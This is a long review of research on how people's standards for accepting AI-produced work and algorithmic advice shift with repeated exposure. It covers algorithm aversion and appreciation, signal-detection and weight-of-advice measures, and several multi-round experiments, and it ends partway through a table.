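# How human judgments of AI-authored work change with repeated exposure

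## What would count as a change in standards

AI-authored work is text, images, code, reports or advice that an AI system has produced wholly or mainly. Many people now judge such work as an ordinary part of their jobs. Programmers approve or send back code that an AI agent wrote, editors read submissions that a chatbot drafted, and doctors weigh diagnoses that a program suggests. Anyone who asks a chatbot a question also has to decide whether to act on the answer. All of these people apply a standard, which is how good the work must seem before they accept, approve or follow it. That standard may change as they see more AI work.

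Psychologists had names for part of this before the current chatbots appeared. *Algorithm aversion* is relying on an algorithm less than on a human whose advice is as good or worse. *Algorithm appreciation* is relying more on advice labeled as an algorithm's than on the same advice labeled as a person's. Experiments have found both, but the best-known ones looked at one-off decisions, as Leffrang, Bösch and Müller point out in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023). Such experiments show how much people rely on an algorithm at first, but reveal little about how that would change over a hundred decisions.

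As people see more AI work, their standards for it may relax, tighten or stay level relative to their standards for human work. Suppose a magazine editor scores stories out of ten, and at first prints human stories that score at least 6 but AI stories only if they score at least 7. If a year later she requires 6 for human stories and 6.5 for AI stories, her relative standard has relaxed, even though she is still stricter with AI. If she requires 5 and 6, she has become more lenient with both, and her relative standard has stayed level. If she requires 6 and 8, it has tightened.

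Real editors don't publish their bars. What researchers can usually observe is how often people say yes.

### One acceptance rate, three causes

An acceptance rate depends on how good the submissions are, how strict the reviewer's standards are and how closely she reads. Suppose half the submissions are good, and she accepts 50% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 submissions, she accepts 25 good and 5 bad, a rate of 30%. If her rate is 42% some months later, a change in any of the three could explain the rise.

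Perhaps the work got better. If 80 of every 100 submissions are now good, the same reviewer with the same habits accepts 40 good ones and 2 bad ones. Or perhaps she lowered the bar, and 65% of the good work and 19% of the bad now gets through. Or her attention faded, and she passes 56% of the good and 28% of the bad. One way to arrive at those last figures is to read 70% of the pile with the old care, skim the rest, and approve seven in ten of the skimmed items whatever their quality. (Skimming alone would not raise the rate. If she approved only three in ten of the items she skimmed, she would still accept 30% overall, just with more mistakes in both directions.)

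| | Share of submissions that are good | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Overall acceptance | Bad work among accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 17% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Better submissions | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% | 5% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Lower standard | 50% | 65% | 19% | 42% | 23% | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Less attention | 50% | 56% | 28% | 42% | 33% | 0.73 | 0.22 |

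The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart from how readily she says yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive recommendations from an AI. Call the share of good work accepted H and the share of bad work accepted F, and let z turn a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(10%) = −1.28. Then

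d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling good work from bad. A positive c means she leans towards rejecting work, and a negative c means she leans towards accepting it. Lowering the standard lowers c and leaves d′ almost unchanged. Fading attention cuts d′ nearly in half. In this example it also lowers c, because the reviewer approves most of what she skims, so an analyst who calculated only c would mistake skimming for a lower standard.

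Berger and colleagues pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, whose judges ranged from dermatologists to online volunteers. When a person and the AI disagreed, the person switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These people leaned heavily towards their own first answer and were also not very good at spotting when to abandon it.

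To calculate H and F, someone other than the reviewer has to find out which submissions were good, including the ones she rejected. A second panel can grade a sample without seeing her verdicts, or an experimenter can plant errors and count how many she catches. Experimenters usually plant only a few errors, so a reviewer may catch them all, and a rate of 100% makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends estimating d′ over several items and adding half to the count of catches and one to the number of errors. This correction turns five out of five into 92%.

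Measurements that are easier to collect help less. The rate of defects found after acceptance would distinguish the better-submissions case (5% bad) from the other two, but a small sample could easily miss the difference between those two (23% and 33%). Reading time and the number of comments measure attention more directly, but a reviewer may also comment less because the work has fewer problems. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who review AI-written code, has this limitation. Approvals rose and comments fell, but the study had no direct measure of the code's quality.

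### Weight of advice

Numerical advice allows a finer measure than yes or no. The experimenter asks for a first estimate, shows the advice, and asks for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the person moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 116 has moved 16 of the 40 points toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.4. The weight ranges from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely. Leffrang and colleagues report that people in earlier experiments typically gave advice a weight of 0.30–0.35. Researchers would expect a sensible judge to average the two numbers, which is a weight of 0.5.

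If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula's denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so cases of complete agreement drop out of the data. Because the formula uses absolute distances, a person who reacts against the advice and moves from 100 to 84 also scores 0.4.

Yes-or-no advice raises the same difficulty about agreement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. It divides the loss from bad decisions into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. This distinction is similar to the one between c and d′, with the advantage that it weights errors by their consequences.

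A rising weight of advice is still ambiguous, because the advice may have improved or the person may have lost confidence in her own estimates. Leffrang and colleagues controlled for the quality of the advice by giving all participants the same advice. The participants forecast river levels over ten rounds, and half believed that the advice came from an algorithm while half believed that it came from a human expert. Any systematic difference between the groups must come from the label, or from how people respond to experience under that label.

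### The comparison with human work

Without a human comparison over the same period, it is impossible to tell a change in how people judge AI from a change in how they judge everything. Suppose the weight given to the algorithm had risen from 0.30 to 0.45 over the ten rounds, and the weight given to the expert from 0.35 to 0.50. People would have learned that the task was hard and that help was worth having, not relaxed their standard for algorithms in particular. Similarly, a code reviewer with a growing backlog may approve everyone's work with less scrutiny.

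Outside the laboratory, human and AI submissions differ in quality, and researchers cannot swap the labels. Economists and statisticians who study discrimination in lending and policing have struggled with the same problem for decades. One common method compares acceptance rates, which misleads when one group's applications are better. Another compares how accepted cases turn out. If one group repays its loans more often, the bank may have demanded more of that group. This method can mislead too. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) describes a hypothetical bank that lends to anyone at least 50% likely to repay. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and borrowers in the other 64%, even though the bank applies the same standard to both, because the first group contains more very safe applicants. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome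 Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) used 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to show that this kind of error also distorts results in practice.

Gaebler and Goel prove that comparing both acceptance rates and outcomes gives much stronger evidence than either comparison alone. If a group is accepted less often and its accepted cases turn out better, then under a fairly mild assumption that group was held to a higher standard. So if reviewers accept AI work less often than human work, and the AI work they accept later proves sounder, their standard for AI is stricter. The opposite pattern suggests a laxer standard. When the two comparisons conflict, the data don't show which standard is stricter.

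I think of the test as useful and limited.

It shows which of the two bars is higher but not by how much, so a reviewer whose bias against AI shrank by half would get the same result before and after. It also depends on the mild assumption, roughly that both groups are equally hard to judge, which fails if a reviewer reads human work carefully and skims AI work. In the table above, the reviewer whose attention faded accepts more work than at the start, and more of it turns out bad. A lower bar would produce the same pattern, so telling it apart from faded attention still requires a measure of discrimination such as d′.

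### The same people over time

Exposure takes months to build up, so researchers often compare experienced users with new ones instead of waiting. But dissatisfied people leave, which can make experienced users look more lenient even if nobody's standards have changed. Suppose 100 people start using AI to draft letters. Fifty are easy-going and accept half of the drafts, and fifty are strict and accept a fifth, for an average of 35%. If forty of the strict users give up during the year and everyone keeps the same standards, the sixty who remain accept 45% on average, ten points more than the newcomers.

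Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, had this problem in its own usage data. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, or about 4 points after adjusting for task, model, type of use and country. Claude judged whether conversations succeeded, so these figures measure results, not users' standards. Anthropic warns that early adopters may have differed from the start, and that the data exclude people who signed up a year ago and then quit. Statistical adjustments of this kind can't correct for those missing users.

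Following the same people avoids the problem, provided the researchers track who drops out, because each person serves as her own baseline. But a coding agent may get several upgrades over seven months, and the work a reviewer judges later is then better than the work she judged earlier. So even a study that follows individuals needs some check on the quality of the work.

### Exposure to what

Repeated exposure can mean seeing one picture or paragraph several times, using one system for months, or meeting all kinds of AI work from many sources. Judgments can change at one of these levels without changing at the others. For example, someone who learns that a particular coding agent writes poor tests may not change their opinion of AI-written news.

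People's impressions of an AI carry over from one task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy in each task. An estimate of the AI's accuracy that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher in the next.

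One AI system's failure can also affect how people judge another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, in which people generalized from one government algorithm's failure to a different algorithm more than from one official's failure to a different official. The paper suggests this happens because people see AI systems as alike, as they often see members of an unfamiliar group. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) tests whether one chatbot's immoral behaviour affects attitudes to chatbots in general. If judgments carry over in this way, a person's standard for a reliable system could tighten because of another system's mistakes, and a researcher who recorded only that person's experience with the reliable system would miss the cause.

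### Calibration, habituation and familiarity

Calibration is changing one's trust to match how good the work has proved to be. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define it as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Habituation is paying less attention to each item after many similar ones. People may also come to like AI work simply because they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect.

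Calibration can lower a standard for good reasons. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best threshold for correcting a statement, expressed as how many times likelier the evidence must be if the statement is wrong than if it is right:

threshold = (share true / share wrong) × (value of leaving a true statement alone + cost of changing it) / (value of catching an error + cost of missing it)

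With equal stakes and half the statements wrong, the threshold is 1. If only a fifth are wrong, it rises to 4, and the checker should let more doubtful statements stand. If errors then became four times as important to catch, it would return to 1. A reviewer who follows this rule still wants the same confidence that a piece of work is good, but the track record supplies part of it, so she needs less from the work itself. Her c will fall, and a researcher will record a more relaxed standard. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the track record is real.

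She may also be slow to calibrate. Biswas and colleagues found that people revised their beliefs about the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but at roughly half the rate implied by probability theory. If her standard is still drifting after many sessions, she could therefore still be calibrating.

Habituation has a stricter meaning in the laboratory than in conversation. *Habituation to pain*, a review of experiments on repeated pain, cites Rankin and colleagues' 2009 definition of it as "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation". The definition excludes tired muscles and dulled senses, so missing bugs out of tiredness at the end of a ten-hour day would not count. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe the process as learning to ignore what doesn't matter, and add that it can be specific to the setting in which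 it developed. A reviewer could therefore become inattentive to AI work while staying alert to her colleagues' work.

Reviewers may check less because they have become habituated, or because checking takes time and they have sensibly calibrated their effort to a low error rate. Changing the conditions is a better test than measuring attention alone. If the work gets worse and the errors come to light, a calibrated reviewer should check more closely, while a habituated one may approve the bad work without noticing the change. A few weeks without AI submissions should make a habituated reviewer more attentive, since habituated responses tend to recover with time away, but the break gives a calibrated reviewer no new evidence and so no reason to change her standard.

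## What people do after seeing an algorithm make a mistake

The idea that experience turns people against algorithms comes largely from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In three, participants played an admissions officer and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well past MBA students had done relative to their classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kinds of information. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% larger in the airline task.

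Four of the experiments varied what participants saw before choosing between human and model forecasts. One group saw human forecasts, usually their own, along with the right answers. Another saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third saw both sets of forecasts and the right answers, and a fourth skipped this stage. In the remaining experiment, everyone saw both sets. The practice stage had 15 forecasts in the MBA task and 10 in the airline task. Each participant then chose whether the human or model forecasts would determine a cash bonus. In the first experiment, this choice covered ten forecasts, each worth $1 if it came within five percentiles of the truth.

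Most participants who had seen the model's forecasts bet on the human, while those who had not either preferred the model or split about evenly. Dietvorst and colleagues plot the exact shares and report statistical tests of the differences, which can be used to estimate roughly how large the gaps were. The last column below compares people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who never saw the model's.

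| Task | Rival to the model | Participants | Model's average miss in practice | Human's average miss in practice | Drop in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | Oneself | 361 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | about 40 points |
| MBA students | Another participant | 354 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | about 24 points |
| Airline passengers | Oneself | 410 | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | about 13 points |
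| Airline passengers (repeat) | Oneself | 1,036 | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | about 16 points |

Of the people who saw both the model and the human perform, 83% saw the model do better. Even among them, the drop in the share who bet on the model was statistically significant in three of the four experiments, all except the smaller airline experiment. Seeing the human's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the human.

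The drop was smaller in the airline task, where the model outperformed people by a much wider margin. This may be because people respond to quality, but the airline experiments also recruited participants online instead of through a university laboratory and based the bonus on a single forecast.

### A lower opinion or a higher bar

People who stopped choosing the model seem to have thought less of its forecasts and also to have demanded more of a model than of a human.

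In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model missed by 5.1 ranks on average. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts guessed 6.5. The model actually missed by about 4.4. The second group estimated their own average miss at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right. Seeing the forecasts therefore made people's opinion of the model less accurate, though they still thought it was better than they were.

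Confidence ratings suggest that people hold a model to a stricter standard than a human. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Differences in confidence also did not fully explain the effect of seeing the model perform. This interpretation assumes the ratings are accurate, but Dietvorst and colleagues point out that a five-point scale may not fully capture how little people think of a model they have seen fail.

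### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often favor advice from an algorithm over advice from other people. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth), and let them revise their guesses. Some were told that the advice was the average guess of earlier participants, and others were told that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm took the average. In their revised guesses, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people.

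The result held for predicting the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and for predicting how attractive someone would find a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

People's preference for an algorithm's estimate weakened when the alternative was their own. In an experiment with 403 participants, 88% chose to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% chose the algorithm's estimate over their own.

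The preference for algorithmic advice also weakened among experts. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks, including forecasts about Brexit and Tesla's deliveries, to 70 US national security professionals and 301 online participants. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice was labeled as an algorithm's, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the online participants. The professionals made forecasts for a living but had no special experience with this algorithm, so the result is about expertise rather than exposure.

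People can favor an algorithm over a person and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had averaged 314 people's estimates, and others that the advice came from one randomly chosen person. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's 0.24. The appropriate weight was close to 1 for the average and about 0.5 for one stranger's estimate, so participants underweighted the algorithm's advice by much more.

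### Why both results can be true

Logg and colleagues gave their participants no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. When Dietvorst and colleagues withheld feedback, their participants also chose the model at least as often as the human. Logg and colleagues' 403-person experiment reused the materials from the no-feedback condition of Dietvorst and colleagues' smaller airline study.

Other differences made the algorithm look better in Logg and colleagues' experiments. They usually compared it with an anonymous participant or group, whereas most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose between the model and themselves. The tasks and measures also differed. Someone who moves 40% of the way toward an algorithm's advice is fairly receptive by the usual standards of advice-taking, but if she had to choose one forecast, she might well choose her own and be counted as averse.

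*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) removed most of these differences by testing people with and without feedback in one experiment. The 452 online participants played a call center manager forecasting the number of calls on a given day. Their adviser was described as either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", but its forecasts were identical. Some participants practised for eight rounds with the adviser, seeing its forecasts and the right answers, while others practised alone. Everyone then made a ninth forecast, for money, and could revise it after seeing the advice.

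For some of the people who practised with the adviser, its error stayed roughly steady, averaging 5.5%. For the rest, its error fell from 12% in the first round to 4.5% in the eighth. The table gives the weight of advice in the ninth round.

| | No record seen | Steady record seen | Improving record seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry Expert | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Prediction Software | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

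Without a record to go on, people gave the software somewhat more weight than the expert, but the difference was not statistically significant. After eight rounds of a steady record, the software's weight was 0.40, down from 0.75 (p < 0.01), with no comparable drop for the expert. The evidence that people then gave the software less weight than the expert (0.40 versus 0.64) is weaker. That gap was not significant at the 5% level, although the difference in how the record affected the two advisers was.

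In a pilot study, participants' own forecasts were also off by 5.5% on average, so the adviser was about as accurate as they were and its advice should have received a weight of about 0.5. By that measure, people who hadn't seen the software's record trusted it too much. Those who had seen it came closer to the right weight, though at 0.40 they were on the cautious side. Oddly, seeing the same record did not reduce people's reliance on the expert.

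### Showing that a system learns

Participants gave the improving software a weight of 0.64, well above the steady software's 0.40 and not significantly different from the improving expert's 0.55. But the improving software's average error over the eight rounds was larger than the steady software's (6.3% against 5.5%), and the two programs were equally accurate in the last round.

Berger, Adam and colleagues suggest that people turn against algorithms partly because they assume algorithms can't learn. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did rate humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. A record of improvement contradicts that assumption about software, but people may already expect an expert to learn, which would explain why the improving expert gained nothing. Participants may also have expected software whose errors had shrunk in every round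 to do better still in the ninth, which would be a sensible forecast and require no change in their standards.

The researchers had scripted the software to improve smoothly, so it wasn't really learning. They note that real machine-learning systems can also get temporarily worse. They don't know how bad a system's first attempts could be before people gave up on it.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

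A popular explanation for this is that people expect algorithms to be nearly perfect, so they see a mistake as a malfunction when an algorithm makes it but as ordinary when a human does. Part of this is true. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly.

But they expected too much of themselves as well. They thought they would get about 17 states exactly right, and people actually got about 2, so they overestimated themselves by a larger factor than they overestimated the model. After ten rounds of practice, people who had seen the model's forecasts expected 15 exact hits from it, and people who had seen only their own expected 8 from themselves. Both expectations had roughly halved. In the smaller airline experiment, people who had watched the model said that it did about as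 well as they had expected. (They answered at the end, so they may have misremembered their expectations.)

Dietvorst and colleagues tested another version of the explanation, that people want a chance at a perfect answer and think a human is more likely to give one. In every condition, people thought the model was more likely to be exactly right. Even among participants who rated the model's chances of perfection above their own, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

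Later work by Dietvorst and Bharti, which Antoniou (2025) reviews in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, proposes that each additional unit of error bothers people less as the error grows. For example, if the displeasure an error causes equals the square root of its size, an algorithm that is always 4 ranks off causes a displeasure of 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and 9 ranks off the other half has a larger average error, 4.5, but causes an average displeasure of only 1.5, so someone with these feelings would choose the person. This could explain a preference for erratic humans over steady algorithms, but it doesn't fit the airline experiment well, because participants there thought the model was more likely to be exactly right.

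Two further results are evidence against the idea that people demand perfection from algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Slightly modified forecasts are still imperfect, so people who insisted on perfection should have rejected them. In the call-center experiment, people came to accept the improving software even though its first forecast had a 12% error, the worst of any adviser's forecasts.

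People react differently to an algorithm's mistakes than to their own. In the first MBA experiment, confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts went from 2.7 to 2.5 after they saw how badly they had done, which was not a statistically significant change.

### The average over many experiments

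The largest recent synthesis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It reports preferences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with positive numbers favoring AI. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). According to a summary by MIT Sloan, people tend to favor AI for tasks such as predicting a product's future sales.

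These two figures are more informative than a single average, but using the paper's supplement to weight each type of task by its number of samples gives an average *d* of about −0.26. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from experiments on consumers and got −0.21. With a *d* of −0.21, a randomly chosen rating of an AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 44% of the time.

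Zehnle and colleagues also found that the aversion has shrunk. The average was −0.42 in work published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in work published since 2020. In the recent work, beliefs about AI were neutral on average (0.02), but feelings (−0.17) and behavior (−0.19) still favored humans. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also tested publication year, but its abstract doesn't list year among the factors that made a difference.

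This trend is weak evidence that individuals become less resistant to AI with exposure. Later experiments had different participants and often different tasks, and the AI systems people had in mind had improved. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that resistance to AI often results from how researchers study it, so changes in method could explain some of the decline. The averages also combine experiments in which people saw the algorithm make mistakes, like Dietvorst and colleagues', with experiments in which they didn't, like Logg and colleagues'.

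Both syntheses also stop early, one at 2022 and the other at 2023, so they provide little evidence about people who use chatbots every day. Newer results are mixed. Antoniou asked people to judge whether answers to economics questions were correct, and found no sign that they favored answers attributed to human economists over those attributed to AI chatbots. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly in a simple choice between a human and an algorithm. Some switched to the algorithm after learning more about it, though many did not. However, *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and Feng, 2026) pooled 46 tourism experiments from 2019 to 2025 and found an overall preference for humans. People's neutral opinions of AI did not carry over into their choices, as in Zehnle and colleagues' recent data.

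### Why one session is too short

In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment, participants made a single choice after at most 15 practice forecasts and could not change it later. Berger, Adam and colleagues measured reliance once, after eight rounds. Neither experiment could have detected a later recovery or further decline in reliance on the algorithm.

The participants were also still learning when the experiments ended. In the larger airline experiment, ten rounds cut the number of exact hits that people expected from the model from 30 to 15, when the truth was 6. Someone would revise this much if they treated their first impression as equivalent to six rounds of evidence:

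(6 × 30 + 10 × 6) / 16 = 15

After fifty rounds, the same person would expect about 9, so most of the remaining error would be gone.

More experience with the model could increase or decrease people's reliance on it. People who had seen both sets of forecasts overestimated how often the model was exactly right, but they also overestimated how far off it was on average. More experience should correct both mistakes. Learning that exact hits are rare would make the model less attractive, while learning that its typical miss is small would make it more attractive. The first ten rounds don't show which effect would be stronger.

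Outside the laboratory, people who give up on a tool stop seeing how well it performs, so a bad first impression can go uncorrected. Experiments that keep giving people an algorithm's advice for dozens of rounds can show whether their reliance on it recovers, but not how many of them would have chosen to keep seeing it for that long.

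## Taking algorithmic advice over dozens of rounds and several weeks

For *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (2021), Filiz, Judek and colleagues had 143 students at a German university each forecast the price of a fictional share 40 times in November 2020. Each time, the students could predict a rise or fall themselves or leave the prediction to a computer, and a correct prediction earned 50 cents either way. The researchers told the students that the computer was right 70% of the time and used test questions to check that they understood.

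The price depended on four factors, which the students saw before each round, and on a random shock, which reversed the outcome 30% of the time. The computer calculated the effect of the four factors and ignored the shock, using only information the students also had. Students could do the same calculation with pen, paper and a pocket calculator, but this was laborious and no more accurate, and only five of them did it consistently. Intuition was right about half the time. Over the whole session, a student could expect to earn €14 by always using the computer, compared with €10 by always guessing.

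| Rounds | Decisions left to the computer |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25% |
| 6–10 | 42% |
| 11–15 | 46% |
| 16–20 | 49% |
| 21–25 | 51% |
| 26–30 | 52% |
| 31–35 | 50% |
| 36–40 | 51% |

In the first round, 72% of the students relied on themselves rather than the computer. They had not yet seen it make a mistake, so their reluctance can't have been a reaction to one, although they knew it would be wrong 30% of the time. Their use of the computer doubled over the first 20 rounds and then stopped growing.

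After each round the students saw how much they had earned and how much they would have earned by always using the computer. Luck makes this comparison unreliable at first. Someone who guesses at random has about a 36% chance of matching or beating the computer over five rounds, 12% over twenty and 4% over forty. That could explain why the students were slow to switch to the computer, but not why the shift stopped halfway, since the evidence for the computer kept getting stronger. It is unclear from the averages whether half the students had switched completely or most were alternating.

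The students could rely only on the computer or themselves, so the experiment can't show whether their standard for a computer changed relative to their standard for another person.

### One bad forecast, then nine good ones

Leffrang and colleagues' river-level experiment does allow that comparison, because only the adviser's label differed. Participants managed flood defenses and lost money for every centimeter their sandbag wall was too high or too low. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money. The advice in the other nine rounds was good. After attention checks, 87 people remained, 42 with the "algorithm" and 45 with the "expert".

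Leffrang and colleagues found almost no difference between the algorithm and the expert in how much the weight of their advice changed from the first round to the second (0.007, with a standard error of 0.137). If people punish algorithms more harshly for errors, the algorithm should have lost more weight than the expert. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight of advice rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert after adjusting for age and gender, and by 0.32 more after also adjusting for people's initial expectations.

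These estimates are very imprecise. The first misses the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the second only just reaches it. The 95% confidence interval for the second runs from about 0.01 to 0.62, when the average weight of advice was only 0.36, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The analysis compares only two of the ten rounds, with one forecast per person in each, and includes only 76 people, partly because some people's weights were undefined. The label and the control variables together explain about 1% of the variation, after adjusting for the number of variables. The finding of no difference after the error is just as uncertain, because a sample this small could easily have missed a substantial penalty.

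The design may also have encouraged participants to forgive the adviser's first mistake. With each forecast, they saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, from which they could have seen that the mistake was unusual. People who start using a new AI tool at work rarely get such a record.

### Eighteen days with an inaccurate adviser

Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, followed 401 people who made financial predictions in their daily lives for 18 days. They received advice from either a human or an algorithm, and the advice was either accurate or inaccurate. When it was inaccurate, people used the algorithm's advice less than the human's.

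This penalty was strong at first and then faded along a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, each doubling of the elapsed time brings the same change, so as much happens between day 1 and day 2 as between day 8 and day 16. Half of the change over 18 days is complete soon after day 4. Chacon and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter most and that people's use of advice later stabilizes. Over the whole period, an inaccurate algorithm still ended up with a worse reputation than an equally inaccurate human.

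The two experiments are compatible if people excuse an isolated error but not a pattern of errors, though they differ in too many other ways to establish this. It is also unclear whether Chacon and colleagues' participants thought the algorithm was worse than the human or held it to a higher standard.

### Whichever adviser came first

*Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021) describes an investment experiment that separates those two possibilities. Participants played four games of 24 rounds each. Humans managed the funds in two games and algorithms in the other two, with nearly identical returns. In every round, participants predicted the fund's return, decided whether to invest, and then saw the result. They could not manage the money themselves, so confidence in their own skill played little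 part.

The researchers used these choices to calculate the predicted return at which each person was equally likely to invest or stay out. This threshold comes close to measuring a person's standard directly. For example, someone who invests with a human when she expects at least 0.5%, but with an algorithm only when she expects at least 1%, is stricter with the algorithm even if she predicts the same return from both.

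On average, the 103 participants were equally strict with algorithmic and human managers. But 46 of them invested more often with algorithms, 45 with humans, and 12 showed no preference. Differences in people's thresholds explained 47% of this variation, and differences in their predictions explained 18%. The two sets of differences were uncorrelated, so people who expected more from algorithms did not necessarily demand less of them.

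The preference depended heavily on which type of manager people encountered first. Those who started with an algorithm invested with algorithms 6.9 percentage points more often than with humans, while those who started with a human did so 3.3 points less often. Most of this effect came through the thresholds. Fenneman and colleagues suggest that people treat the first type as normal and want a better return before they try the other type. That might help explain why people readily accept algorithms for web searches, which few of them ever had a person do, but hesitate over self-driving cars.

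The researchers had not planned this comparison, and another explanation is possible. The type of manager that came first also tended to appear earlier in the session overall. If people became choosier about every fund over time, they would seem to favor whichever type they had met first.

### Expectations carried from one task to another

People may first encounter an AI system in a different task. In Biswas and colleagues' preregistered experiment of 7,200 decisions across three tasks, the simulated AI was right 30% of the time in grammar checking, 60% in travel planning and 90% in questions about images. The order of the tasks varied. Each task had ten rounds, and in each round people either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one.

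People's opinion of the AI at the end of one task affected what they expected of it in the next. Once the researchers accounted for that opinion, the AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task had no detectable further effect. Two people could therefore see the AI perform equally well, draw different conclusions, and begin the next task with different expectations.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict for real chatbots. If a system answers questions about images well, a user may reasonably suspect that it is capable in general and expect somewhat better grammar from it too. That inference misled people in this experiment because the researchers had fixed the three accuracies independently. People were also slow to correct their beliefs, so a misleading first estimate could last for much of a ten-round task.

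### Learning about the adviser and learning about oneself

People may come to rely more on an AI because their opinion of it improves or because they lose confidence in their own ability. Biswas and colleagues asked about both after every round. The odds that a person let the AI answer were about 21% higher when their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when their confidence in their own ability was 10 points higher. Each relationship held after accounting for the other, so people can come to rely more on an AI even if their opinion of it hasn't changed.

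In the share-price experiment, the feedback probably taught the students more about their own intuition than about the computer. They knew from the start that the computer was right 70% of the time, so unless they disbelieved this, they had little left to learn about it. Filiz and colleagues also interpret the results as overconfident forecasters learning their limits. On this reading, the students kept the same standard for the computer and discovered that their own forecasts didn't meet it.

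In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) had 88 people play 50 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against a human opponent, with recommendations from an algorithm. In each round, the players made a choice, saw the recommendation and could then switch. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they rejected its advice about as often in the second half of the game (51% of the time) as in the first (49%).

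In this game, the better the algorithm's advice was in the early rounds, the less often players rejected it later. The success of their own first choices made no detectable difference.

They were also harder on the algorithm than on themselves, as the percentage of players who rejected the next piece of advice shows:

| Result of the round | After following the advice | After rejecting the advice |
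|---|---|---|
| Win | 21% | 55% |
| Draw | 28% | 56% |
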